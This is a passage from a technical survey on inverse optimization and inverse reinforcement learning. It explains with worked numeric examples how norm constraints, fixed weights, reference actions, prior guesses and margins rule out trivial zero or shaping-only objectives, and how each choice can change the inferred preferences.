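|---|---|---|
| θ1 = 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.15 |
| θ1 = −1 | (−1, 0) | 0.79 |
| θ2 = 1 | (0, 1) | 0.12 |
| θ2 = −1 | (1, −1) | 1.09 |

The answer is (0, 1), and it is certain to be the global minimum because the problem on each edge is convex. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues apply the method to a harder objective, the worst expected loss over all probability distributions close to the data. This gives 2n conic programs. Babier and colleagues minimize the ordinary loss for a linear forward problem and get 2n linear programs. They point out that other norms may require an exponential number of programs. The 1-norm sphere has 2ⁿ facets, so with 20 features the ∞-norm needs 40 programs and the 1-norm needs more than a million. The 2-norm sphere is curved and has no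 facets.

The reason for choosing the ∞-norm is therefore computing time, not what the decision-maker is likely to want. The choice can still affect the inferred objective.

### The inferred cost is a row of the constraint matrix

For a linear forward problem, there is often a formula for the answer. Chan, Lee and Terekhov derived it for one observation in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit* (2019). The feasible set is again all x satisfying Gx ≥ h, and they assume it is full-dimensional. If the observation x̂ lies strictly inside this set, only the zero cost makes it optimal. Requiring the cost to have unit length excludes zero and leaves the exact inverse problem with no solution, so they minimize a measure of misfit instead.

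Let gᵢ be the i-th row of G, and let sᵢ = gᵢ·x̂ − hᵢ be the *slack*, the amount by which x̂ satisfies the i-th constraint with room to spare. By linear programming duality, the suboptimality loss of θ is the smallest value of Σ yᵢsᵢ among all the ways of writing θ as Σ yᵢgᵢ with nonnegative multipliers yᵢ. If θ has length 1, the triangle inequality gives

1 = ‖Σ yᵢgᵢ‖ ≤ Σ yᵢ‖gᵢ‖.

The loss also equals Σ (yᵢ‖gᵢ‖)(sᵢ/‖gᵢ‖), a sum of the ratios sᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ with weights that add up to at least 1. It therefore can't be lower than the smallest ratio, and it reaches that value when the inferred cost vector θ is the corresponding constraint's row divided by its norm. The analyst only has to compute one ratio for each constraint and pick the smallest. Chan, Lee and Terekhov state this result for the 1-norm, but the argument works for any norm.

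Babier and colleagues extend the formula to many observations. If all the observations are feasible for the same forward problem, the analyst can replace them with their average without changing the answer. In their application to radiotherapy planning for head and neck cancer, the forward problem has on the order of 100,000 variables, so a formula has a large advantage over solving two programs for each variable.

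In the noisy example, the average choice is (0.21, 0.12), a point inside the triangle ABC. The slacks are 0.12 for the side with row (0, 1), 0.30 for the side with row (2, −1), and 0.79 for the side between B and C, with row (−1, 0). Dividing by the length of each row gives the losses to compare:

| Norm | Loss in direction (0, 1) | Loss in direction (2, −1) | Inferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
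| None | 0.12 | 0.30 | neither, since zero has no loss |
| 2-norm | 0.12 | 0.134 | (0, 1) |
| ∞-norm | 0.12 | 0.15 | (0, 1) |
| 1-norm | 0.12 | 0.10 | (2, −1) |

With the 2-norm or the ∞-norm, the analyst concludes that the decision-maker dislikes the second feature, but with the 1-norm, the analyst concludes from the same 100 choices that the decision-maker likes it. Because the vector (2, −1) is longer than (0, 1) in all three norms, normalization reduces its loss relative to that of (0, 1), but only the 1-norm reduces it enough to change which vector has the lower loss.

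The choice of misfit also matters. Chan, Lee and Terekhov also consider the distance from x̂ to the nearest point that is optimal under θ. This distance does not depend on the length of θ, so the norm on θ only rescales the answer, and the norm used for the distance determines which row has the smallest ratio. A third measure is the relative loss, where the ratio to minimize, sᵢ/|hᵢ|, contains no norm.

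They illustrate the measures with the observation (2.5, 3) and four constraints:

- 2x1 + 5x2 ≥ 10
- 2x1 − 3x2 ≥ −6
- 2x1 + x2 ≥ 4
- −2x1 − x2 ≥ −10

The suboptimality loss normalized by the 1-norm, and distances in the 1-norm, 2-norm and ∞-norm, all select the row (2, −3), which would mean that the decision-maker wants little of x1 and a lot of x2. The relative loss selects (−2, −1), which would mean that the decision-maker wants a lot of both. The relative loss requires no choice of norm, but its result depends on where each feature's zero is set. Adding 10 to every value of x1 would change the right-hand sides hᵢ, and hence the ratios, without changing the choice the decision-maker faced.

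### What the norm assumes

A norm adds up or compares weights on different features, so it depends on their units. Suppose the second feature is time in hours, so C takes two hours. If the analyst records it in minutes instead, C becomes (1, 120), and the analyst must divide every weight on time by 60 to describe the same preferences. The direction (0, 1) becomes (0, 1/60), and scaling it to length 1 raises its loss from 0.12 to 7.2. The direction (2, −1) becomes (2, −1/60), with a loss of about 0.15. All three norms now select the objective under which the decision-maker likes spending time, although neither the options nor the choices have changed.

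Dividing each feature by its standard deviation or range removes the dependence on whether time is measured in hours or minutes, but the new units depend on which options are in the data.

A norm constraint also favours extreme objectives when the data are noisy. The best θ is a row of the constraint matrix, so it lies on the edge of the set of objectives that make some option optimal. Both candidates in the example are on the edge of the wedge for A, where A ties with another option. The objective (1, 1) lies inside the wedge and ranks the options by how often the decision-maker chose them. Scaled to a 2-norm of 1, it has a loss of 0.233, nearly twice that of (0, 1), because all 21 choices of B and C add to its loss, while the 15 choices of B add nothing to the loss of (0, 1).

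This preference comes from combining the norm with a loss that counts ties as successes. If the decision-maker had always picked A, every θ of length 1 in the wedge would have zero loss, and (1, 1) would be as good as the edges, but a few stray choices rule out the whole interior.

Ties also make the inferred objective a poor predictor. Under (0, 1), an analyst can predict that the decision-maker will avoid C, but not whether it will choose A or B, even though it chose A more than five times as often. *Inverse Learning* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2020) describes the same problem for continuous choices. A cost vector perpendicular to one of the constraints makes a whole face of the feasible region optimal. A solver may then return any point on that face, even if another is much closer to the observations.

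Chan, Lee and Terekhov propose a measure of fit, the *coefficient of complementarity*, that resembles R² in regression. It is 1 minus the ratio of the best row's loss to the average loss over all rows, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the noisy example with the 1-norm, the losses are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.79, and the coefficient is about 0.70, which looks like a reasonably good fit. The coefficient is that high mostly because the third row fits so badly, and it does not show that a row with the opposite sign on the second feature fits almost as well as the best one.

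### Small changes in the data

Because the answer must be one of a finite number of rows, it stays the same as the data change until two rows tie, and then it jumps. In the example, the loss in direction (0, 1) is proportional to the number of choices of C, and the loss in direction (2, −1) to the number of choices of B. With the 2-norm, the inferred direction is (0, 1) as long as the decision-maker chose C less than about 45% as often as B, and here the figure is 40%. If the decision-maker had chosen C once more and A once less, the loss would be 0.14 for (0, 1) and 0.134 for (2, −1), so the inferred direction would change to (2, −1).

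Shahmoradi and Lee (2019) demonstrate such jumps with continuous data in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*. Their feasible region is a square with both coordinates between 0 and 2.5, and four observed points lie near its upper right corner. The method minimizes the total distance from the observations to points optimal under a cost vector of unit length. The total is 1.4 for the cost (0, −1), under which the decision-maker cares only about making x2 large. Moving two observations by 0.1 in each coordinate raises this total to 1.6, while the total for (−1, 0) becomes 1.4. The analyst would now conclude that the decision-maker cares only about x1.

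An outlier has the same effect. Adding a fifth point near the bottom of the square's right-hand side to the original four raises the total for (0, −1) to 3.6, and (−1, 0) now has the lowest total, 1.9. Every point on the right-hand side is then optimal, so a solver may return the bottom right corner, which is far from four of the five observations.

Shahmoradi and Lee distinguish two kinds of stability. *Inverse stability* is the smallest change in the data after which a method returns none of its original cost vectors. *Forward stability* concerns how far the solutions under an inferred cost vector can be from the observations. They note that the two often conflict. They also point out that if 10% of the observations are errors far from the rest, those errors can determine the cost vector however large the dataset is. More data would not make the norms agree either. If the decision-maker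 kept choosing A, B and C in the proportions 79, 15 and 6, the 1-norm and the 2-norm would still give opposite answers.

Their own method minimizes a quantile of the errors instead of the sum, so a chosen fraction of the observations has no influence. It also looks for a set of cost vectors whose solutions stay within a given distance of the remaining data. This addresses the instability directly, but the analyst must decide in advance how much data to ignore and what distance is acceptable, and the resulting problem is a large mixed-integer program.

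### Why unit length is not enough for rewards

All of these results assume that zero is the only degenerate objective. If each option has its own cost, or each state its own reward, a constant objective can also have length 1. In the noisy example, minimizing the loss is certain to return one. With separate costs for A, B and C, the average loss is

0.79cA + 0.15cB + 0.06cC − min(cA, cB, cC),

which is zero only when the three costs are equal. The minimizers of 2-norm length 1 are therefore (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and its negative.

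The formula based on slacks fails in the same way. The three components of a choice satisfy an equation, which contributes the rows (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). These rows have zero slack at every feasible point, so one of them always has the smallest ratio. Chan, Lee and Terekhov rule this out by assuming a full-dimensional feasible set, as do Babier and colleagues in later work.

To make a norm constraint work, the analyst must remove the degenerate part of the objective before measuring its length. For a single choice, subtracting the average cost from each option's cost is enough. A constant objective then becomes zero, and the norm constraint excludes it. On the noisy data, this gives costs of (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) with the 2-norm, so A and B tie and C is worse. The 1-norm and the ∞-norm now select the same direction as the 2-norm. The 1-norm selected the opposite tie when the objective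 was a pair of feature weights, so its result depends on how the analyst describes the options.

In a Markov decision process, subtracting the mean from the reward does not exclude all degenerate rewards, because potential shaping can produce ones that already average zero. An example is the reward described earlier for the three-option process, which gives 9, 0 and −9 for going to A, B and C and −1, 0 and 1 for each step spent there. Dividing it by its 2-norm, about 12.8, gives a degenerate reward with zero mean and unit 2-norm.

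One way to remove all the shaping at once is to choose a reference policy, compute its value V(s) under the reward in question, and replace the reward by

r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

This transformation is a case of potential shaping, so it does not change which policies are optimal. If r is degenerate, every action in a state has the value V(s), and the new reward is zero everywhere. Two rewards that differ only by shaping give the same new reward. Suppose, for example, that the steps spent in A, B and C have rewards of 0, −1 and −3 and that going there has no reward. With a reference policy that chooses among the three at random, the new rewards are 12, 3 and −15 for going to A, B and C, and 0 for staying. Adding the degenerate reward from the previous paragraph before the transformation does not change these numbers. Dividing by the length, which is about 19.4 for the new reward in this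 example, excludes every degenerate reward only if the transformation is applied first.

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020 to measure the distance between reward functions, uses the same order of operations. It first puts each reward into a *canonical* form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. This form is R(s,a,s′) plus γ times the average reward for leaving s′, minus the average reward for leaving s, minus γ times the overall average reward. EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards by their correlation, which ignores scale. The analyst chooses the distribution of states and actions used for the averages, so the computation does not require the transition probabilities. Pauwels and colleagues apply a similar principle in their constraint on running costs in control theory.

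How the analyst removes the degenerate part can affect the answer when the data are noisy. Suppose the 100 choices were 79 of A, 12 of B and 9 of C, and the analyst uses the 1-norm. If the analyst subtracts the average cost before normalizing, they conclude that A and B tie and C is worse. Subtracting the cost of B from every option also turns constant objectives into zero, but the conclusion is then that A and C tie and B is worse.

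## Fixed coefficients, fixed sums and prior guesses

A norm constraint excludes the zero objective without favouring either sign of any weight, but it makes the problem nonconvex. An analyst can instead impose one linear equation, such as θ1 = 1 or θ1 + θ2 = 1. Its solutions form a line or plane that misses the origin, so the constraint is convex and excludes zero. It also excludes half of all directions, so the analyst has to assume that the decision-maker's objective is not among them.

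When that assumption holds and the demonstrations are exactly optimal, the choice of equation changes only the scale of the weights, not the behaviour they predict. In a simulated control problem from *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018), the true weights on three squared quantities are (0.507, 0.845, 0.169), a vector of length 1. Setting the last weight to 1 gives (3, 5, 1), and making the weights sum to 1, as the paper does with its estimates, gives (0.33, 0.56, 0.11).

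In the three-option example, the consistent objectives under each equation depend on which option the decision-maker picks:

| Normalization | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 = 1 | θ2 ≥ −1/2 | none | θ2 ≤ −1/2 |
| θ2 = 1 | θ1 ≥ 0 | θ1 ≤ 0 | none |
| θ1 + θ2 = 1 | 0 ≤ θ1 ≤ 2 | θ1 ≤ 0 | θ1 ≥ 2 |
| θ1 + θ2 = 1, no negative weights | 0 ≤ θ1 ≤ 1 | only (0, 1) | none |

If the decision-maker picks A, setting θ1 = 1 excludes only the ray through (0, 1), where the decision-maker ignores the first feature. Setting θ2 = 1 excludes every objective in which θ2 is zero or negative, such as (1, −0.3). That objective explains the choice of A, since it gives A, B and C costs of 0, 1 and 0.4.

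When an entry is marked "none", the analyst can tell that the assumed sign is wrong. Noisy data remove this warning. With 79 choices of A, 15 of B and 6 of C, no nonzero objective fits exactly, so the analyst minimizes the suboptimality loss and always gets an answer. Setting θ1 = 1 gives (1, −0.5), which means the decision-maker likes the second feature, while setting θ2 = 1 gives (0, 1), which means the decision-maker dislikes it. The ∞-norm method also finds these two points, on two edges of its square, but it then compares all four edges. An analyst who fixes a coefficient searches only one edge, extended into a line.

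### Linear equations and least squares

Fixing one coefficient is common in inverse optimal control, where the demonstrations are trajectories of a machine or a body. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, simulated a controller with four cost terms, each with a true weight of 1. Two terms penalize state variables, one penalizes the size of the input, and one penalizes abrupt changes in the input. Because the cost is scale-invariant, they fixed the weight on input size at 1 and estimated the other three.

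At an optimum where no constraint binds, the derivative of the total cost with respect to each input is zero. The cost is linear in the weights, so each derivative gives a linear equation in the weights, with zero on the other side. Setting one weight to 1 turns its term into a known number. The analyst can move this number to the other side and solve an ordinary system of linear equations for the remaining weights. (If an input is at its limit, the equations also contain an unknown multiplier for that limit.)

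With noisy demonstrations, the equations no longer hold exactly, so the usual approach is to minimize the sum of their squared errors. Halving all the weights divides this sum by four, so least squares without a normalization returns zero for every weight. Menner and Zeilinger prove this for linear systems with quadratic costs. They also prove that the method's average estimate generally differs from the true weights.

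A smaller problem makes the source of this bias visible. Suppose a person corrects a deviation x by applying an input u, and minimizes q(x + u)² + ru², where q is the weight on the deviation that remains and r is the weight on effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(x + u) + ru = 0.

If q = r = 1 and x = 2, the best correction is u = −1. An analyst who sees exactly this correction and sets r = 1 finds q = 1. Now let the corrections vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over many demonstrations, least squares with r = 1 gives

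q = (1 − 0.5²)/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.6,

so the person seems to care less about the deviation than about effort. By the same calculation, setting q = 1 gives r = 0.6, and the person seems to care more about the deviation. The noise in u enters the quantity that multiplies the unknown weight, and a regression on a noisy quantity underestimates its coefficient. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that least squares is generally biased in this setting for that reason, though it has worked well when the noise is small.

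The bias is worse when the analyst fixes a weight whose true value is small. Suppose the true weights are q = 1 and r = 0.01, and the standard deviation of the noise is reduced to 0.05. If the analyst fixes r = 1, q should be 100, but least squares returns about 13. If the analyst fixes q = 1, least squares returns r = 0.0094, close to the true value. If the person does not mind effort, so that the true r is 0, the best correction removes the whole deviation. Fixing r = 1 then gives the equation 0·q = 2 when there is no noise, which has no solution. With any amount of noise, least squares returns q = −1. The inferred cost is then −x² − 2xu, which has no minimum, so it can't be used to predict a correction.

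Setting a weight to the wrong sign can still produce a perfect fit. Suppose the person enjoys effort, with q = 1 and r = −0.5. The best correction is then u = −4, which overshoots. An analyst who sets r = 1 finds that q = −2 solves the equation exactly. But (−2, 1) is the true objective multiplied by −2, so the demonstrated correction maximizes the inferred cost. The analyst can't detect the reversal from the equations alone, since the derivative is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum. Requiring q to be nonnegative would reveal the problem, because no such q solves the equation when r = 1.

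Menner and Zeilinger's own methods avoid the shrinkage by measuring the misfit in the inputs. They choose the weights whose optimal inputs make the recorded inputs most probable. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change the optimal inputs, so every positive multiple of a solution fits equally well. Fixing one weight therefore only picks out one of these multiples, provided that its sign is right. These methods need more computation because they require solving a control problem for each candidate set of weights.

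Rickenbach and colleagues report a result that looks like a partial collapse to zero. They simulated a controller for a pendulum with true weights of (10, 5, 7) and a limit on the input. Noisy recordings almost never show the input exactly at its limit, so the standard least-squares method treats the limit as if it had no effect. At noise levels of both 5% and 10%, the error in the weights was 8.60 in all ten repetitions, to two decimals. An estimate of (10, 0, 0), with the first weight correct and the other two zero, would give this error, since √(5² + 7²) = 8.60. The paper gives only the errors, so the collapse is an inference. Their method, which allows for uncertainty about when the input is at its limit, reduced the error to 0.86 and 1.70 at the two noise levels.

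### Weights that sum to 1

*A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control* (2023) describes fixing the sum of the weights as the typical way to prevent the trivial solution. In the three-option example, this rule happens to exclude no valid direction of the weights when the decision-maker picks A. The components of (0, 1) and of (2, −1) each add up to 1, so the line segment joining them contains a point from every direction in the wedge between them.

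Many analysts also require every weight to be nonnegative. The allowed weights then form a *simplex*, which for two weights is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Nonnegativity often helps, because a negative weight on a squared deviation can leave a control problem without a minimum, and nonnegative weights on convex features guarantee a convex cost. Rouot and Lasserre's constraint on diagonal coefficients is the matrix version of the simplex rule, since their matrices have no negative eigenvalues and a matrix's diagonal entries add up to the sum of its eigenvalues.

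In the example, the nonnegativity requirement excludes objectives such as (1, −0.3) and (3, −1) when the decision-maker picks A. The requirement is more misleading when the decision-maker picks B. The consistent set is then the 90-degree wedge between (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and only its edge at (0, 1) has no negative weight. The analyst gets a single answer and may believe that the data determined it, although the requirement excluded the rest of the wedge.

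Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, state exactly when this happens. If the forward problem is linear with n variables and the demonstration is a corner of the feasible set, the consistent set is an n-dimensional cone. Observing the same decision again does not change it. With at least two variables, infinitely many consistent costs have length 1. Restricting costs to the simplex leaves more than one consistent cost only if the part of the cone with no negative weights has at least two dimensions, and that part can have fewer than two even though the whole cone has n.

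Their example has the constraints x1 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and the demonstration is (0, 0). The consistent costs form a 45-degree wedge between (1, 0) and (1, −1). Every cost in the wedge except those along (1, 0) has a negative second weight, so restricting the weights to the simplex leaves only (1, 0). x2 does not affect this cost, so (0, −5) is as good as (0, 0). Under a cost inside the wedge, such as (2, −1), the demonstration is the only optimum.

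Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a cost drawn from a distribution with a density almost surely has at most one optimal decision. The cost (1, 0) is therefore exceptional, and an analyst without independent knowledge of the signs has little reason to believe it. Ahmadi and colleagues use the simplex only for nonlinear features, where nonnegative weights keep the cost convex, and use unit length for linear costs.

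With noisy data, restricting the weights to the simplex can put all the weight on one feature. Option A has the lowest value of both features, so it is optimal under any nonnegative weights. The average loss over the 100 choices is then 0.21θ1 + 0.12θ2, the weighted sum of the average features. Its minimum on the simplex is at (0, 1), because the second feature has the smaller average. If the second feature is time and the analyst records it in minutes instead of hours, its average rises from 0.12 to 7.2, the minimum moves to (1, 0), and the decision-maker appears to ignore time instead of caring only about it.

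### A reference action with zero reward

Fixing one number is not enough for an objective with many degenerate directions. If each of the three options has its own cost, setting the cost of A to 1 still allows the constant objective (1, 1, 1). Setting it to 0 is better because it leaves (0, 0, 0) as the only constant objective. In a Markov decision process, potential shaping gives one degenerate direction per state, so the corresponding rule sets the reward of a reference action in every state to 0.

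This rule removes all the shaping. Suppose two rewards both give the reference action zero in every state and differ only by v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. At the reference action the difference is zero, so v(s) = γE[v(s′)] in every state. In the state where |v| is largest, the right-hand side has absolute value at most γ|v|, so v must be zero everywhere and the two rewards are the same. The transformation that removes shaping before a norm constraint also puts any reward into this form, if the reference policy always takes the reference action.

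In the earlier three-option process, the rewards for staying in A, B and C are 0, −1 and −3 per step, with γ = 0.9. Each of these three states has only one action, so that action is the reference and its reward becomes 0. If going to A is the reference at the start, the rewards for going to B and C become −9 and −27, the discounted totals of the rewards for staying there. The earlier degenerate reward, with 9, 0 and −9 for going to A, B and C, becomes zero everywhere, whereas a unit-norm constraint only rescaled it.

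The rule still allows the zero reward. If going to A has a reward of 0 and is exactly optimal, the rewards for going to B and C can be any numbers at or below zero. The set of consistent rewards is still a cone with its tip at zero, so the analyst needs a further assumption to set the scale.

In *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, that assumption is a noisy choice rule with noise of known size. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a proof of the main result, which Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. An agent chooses action a with a probability π(a | s) proportional to e raised to the power Q(s,a). Here Q(s,a) is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of these powers over all actions, which is the value of the state in this model.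 Then

log π(a | s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

For the reference action a₀ the reward is zero, so Q(s,a₀) is just the discounted value of the next state, and

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′) | s,a₀].

This equation contains no unknown rewards. It has exactly one bounded solution, which the analyst can compute from the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The rewards of the other actions are then

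r(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a].

In the three-option process, the choice probabilities for A, B and C are 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06. With going to A as the reference, the rewards for going to A, B and C are 0, −1.66 and −2.58. With B as the reference, they are 1.66, 0 and −0.92. The differences between the rewards are the same in both versions, and both predict the observed frequencies exactly. If all three rewards are zero, the predicted probability of each option is one third.

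When the states change from one decision to the next, the choice of reference can affect what the rewards seem to mean. Rust's 1987 study of bus-engine replacement is the standard example in this literature, and Kang explains that its reference action is replacing the engine. Consider a simplified version in which an engine is either new or worn. A manager replaces new engines 1% of the time and worn ones 30% of the time. Replacing an engine leads to a new one in the next period, and keeping it leads to a worn one. With γ = 0.9, the calculation gives:

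| Reference action | Keep a new engine | Keep a worn engine | Replace a new engine | Replace a worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 7.7 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | −4.3 | −0.5 |

If replacement has a reward of 0, a worn engine is less valuable to operate than a new one. If keeping the engine has a reward of 0, both engines are equally good to operate, but replacing a new one is more expensive. Both descriptions fit the manager's behaviour equally well. An economist would prefer to use replacement as the reference because a replacement engine costs about the same whatever the state of the old one, but this fact cannot be inferred from the choices. The interpretation also depends on the value given to the reference. If the analyst gives replacement a reward of −10 instead of 0, every other reward in the first row also falls by 10, and keeping an engine seems to be a cost instead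 of a benefit.

Kang calls the reference-action assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because some reward of this form can explain any behaviour the model allows. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, call the same assumption strong. They explain that econometricians need it to get one exact reward for simulating changes in policy, whereas researchers in inverse reinforcement learning are often content with a set of compatible rewards. The two descriptions are consistent because the assumption doesn't limit how well the model can describe the observed choices, but it is a substantial claim if the analyst treats the resulting numbers as the agent's actual payoffs.

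Recent work relaxes the requirement that one action serve as the reference. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the analyst only needs to know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several such rules. The analyst can use a different reference action in each state, make the rewards in each state average zero, or, in medicine, measure rewards relative to standard care. In the three-option process, the averaging rule gives rewards of 1.41, −0.25 and −1.16 for going to A, B and C.

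*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this general rule into a method. It starts from r(s,a) = log π(a | s), a reward that fits any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability. For the three options, this gives −0.24, −1.90 and −2.81. This reward predicts the observed choices, so it is not degenerate, but it only restates them as payoffs. The method then computes the value of the reference policy to find the potential shaping that makes the reward satisfy the analyst's normalization. The analyst can therefore switch to another normalization without refitting the behaviour.

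A single reference action also causes practical difficulties when it is rare. Its probability enters the equation for V in every state, so an error in estimating it affects the rewards of all the other actions. In the bus example, the reward for keeping a new engine depends on the 1% of cases in which the manager replaces one. If that figure were 2%, the calculated reward would fall from 7.7 to 6.3. The 2025 paper reports that, when the reference action is rare or there are many actions, its method is more stable than an earlier one based on a single reference action.

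Some machine-learning methods restrict the form of the reward instead of normalizing it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to separate reward from shaping in the agent's apparent preference. Kang shows that this split recovers the reward, up to a constant, only if the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, the shaping ambiguity returns. Using a reference action requires none of these conditions, but the analyst has to supply that action's reward.

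### The nearest objective to a prior guess

An analyst may have an estimate of the whole objective before seeing any behaviour. The oldest approach in inverse optimization is to look for the consistent objective closest to this guess:

minimize ‖θ − θ̂‖ over all consistent θ,

where θ̂ is the guess. Ahmed and Guan, in *The Inverse Optimal Value Problem*, trace it to Burton and Toint, who used the 2-norm for their road costs. They add that Ahuja and Orlin later proved a general result for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. If a computer can solve the forward problem in polynomial time, it can also solve this inverse problem in polynomial time. For a linear forward problem, the inverse problem is itself a linear program under these two norms. Chan and colleagues call this distance the most common criterion in the literature for choosing among consistent objectives.

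A guess does not rule out zero. Suppose that the decision-maker picks A and the analyst uses the 2-norm. The result depends on where the guess lies:

| Guess | Nearest consistent objective | Optimal options |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | A |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | A, B |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | A, B, C |

If the guess is already consistent, the method returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest point of the wedge, which is always on an edge or at the tip. For half of all directions in which the guess could point, the result is on an edge, where A ties with another option. If the guess points into the 63 degrees between (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), the result is zero. In general, the result is zero exactly when θ̂·θ ≤ 0 for every consistent θ, because then moving from zero in any consistent direction gets no closer to the guess.

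The norms that give a linear program can make this problem worse. Under the ∞-norm, every point on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) is at distance 1 from the guess (−1, 1), so zero is one of the optimal answers even for this guess, and a solver may return it.

Burton and Toint's road problem is safer. If the planners' estimates are all positive and the observed route does not use every road, a cost that is zero on the route and positive elsewhere is consistent with the driver's choice and has a positive inner product with the estimates. Zero is therefore not the nearest answer under the 2-norm. The answer can still be degenerate. Suppose two roads connect the same two towns, the planners estimate 12 minutes for one and 10 for the other, and the driver takes the 12-minute road. The smallest change that makes this choice optimal sets both estimates to 11. This makes the roads equally good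 instead of reversing the planners' ranking, which the driver's choice contradicted.

This outcome is more acceptable when the analyst wants to influence a decision rather than explain one. Chan and colleagues call these two uses design and estimation. In design, a planner who sets tolls may want to make a particular route optimal with the smallest change in prices. The distance from the present prices then has a practical meaning, and the planner can break a tie with a slightly larger toll. In estimation, the distance depends on the units of the features and the length of the guess, and the observed choices can determine neither.

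The exact method fails when choices are inconsistent, whatever the prior guess. If a decision-maker has picked each of A, B and C at least once, zero is the only objective consistent with those choices, so it is also the consistent objective nearest to the guess. Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, note that exact inverse methods may give no solution or a zero cost vector when the decisions are imperfect.

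Chan and colleagues describe a softer version, which minimizes the average loss plus a constant κ times a penalty for the choice of parameters. Using the squared distance from the guess (1, 1) as the penalty, the 79, 15 and 6 choices in the noisy example give the following answers:

| Weight κ on the guess | Inferred objective | Optimal options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.94) | A |
| 0.1 | (0, 0.4) | A, B |
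| 0.05 | (0, 0) | A, B, C |

Giving more weight to the data moves the answer closer to zero. This is the same shrinkage as before, because the suboptimality loss always favours shorter vectors and the prior guess only limits this effect. An analyst who uses a prior guess to exclude zero must therefore give it enough weight or add a separate normalization.

Elhedhli and Okur face the same trade-off in problems with whole-number variables, where they minimize both the distance from a reference cost and the optimality gap of the demonstration. When they prioritized the distance, the gap grew considerably, so they tried one version that limits the gap and another that minimizes a weighted sum of the distance and the gap. In 95% of 177 test problems, at least one version made the demonstration optimal to within 1%. The inferred costs differed from the reference by more than a third on average,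 so the reference was far from determining them.

### A probability distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward. By Bayes' rule, a reward's *posterior* probability, meaning its probability given the demonstrations, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. To compute the probability of the demonstrations, the analyst needs an assumption about how the expert chooses actions, including between equally good ones.

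Take the simplest such assumption, that the decision-maker picks at random among the optimal options. Suppose that the analyst considers only three objectives in the running example, with these prior probabilities:

| Objective | Prior | After picking A once | After picking A three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 60% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| (3, −1) | 30% | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| (0, 0) | 10% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

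The zero objective predicts A only a third of the time, so each choice of A lowers its odds by a factor of three. Its share of the posterior soon becomes negligible, though it never reaches zero after a finite number of choices. An objective on the edge of the wedge, such as (0, 1), would also lose posterior share, because it predicts A only half of the time. The nearest-to-prior method counts a tie as a complete success and often returns an objective that produces one.

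The prior alone determines the odds between (1, 1) and (3, −1), however. Both predict A with certainty, so the odds stay at two to one no matter how often the decision-maker picks A. The prior alone also determines the odds between two rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The Bayesian method has the advantage of showing the analyst that (3, −1) remains possible, whereas the nearest-to-prior method with a guess of (1, 1) would return only that guess.

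The decline in the zero objective's share also depends on the assumption about how the decision-maker breaks ties. If an indifferent decision-maker always chose A, that share would stay at 10%.

A continuous prior usually gives the zero objective no probability, but it raises a related problem because it gives some probability to objectives close to zero. If length and direction are independent in the prior, the demonstrations do not change the total probability of objectives shorter than 0.1, because optimal choices carry no information about the length of θ.

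## Margins over alternative policies

An analyst with a prior guess can choose between (1, 1) and (3, −1) by picking the one closer to that guess. The original fix in inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the *margin*, the amount by which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for a reward that "maximally differentiates" the observed policy from worse ones. A degenerate reward makes all policies equally good, so its margin is zero, and any reward with a positive margin is preferable. This preference also excludes constant rewards and pure potential shaping, which a norm constraint alone would allow.

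### Ng and Russell's linear program

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the program for a known policy π and a reward R(s) for each state. Let g(s,a) be the entry for state s in (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R. This is how much the expected value of the next state falls if the agent takes action a once and then returns to π. The analyst chooses R to

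maximize Σₛ minₐ g(s,a) − λ‖R‖₁,

subject to g(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and alternative action, and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state.

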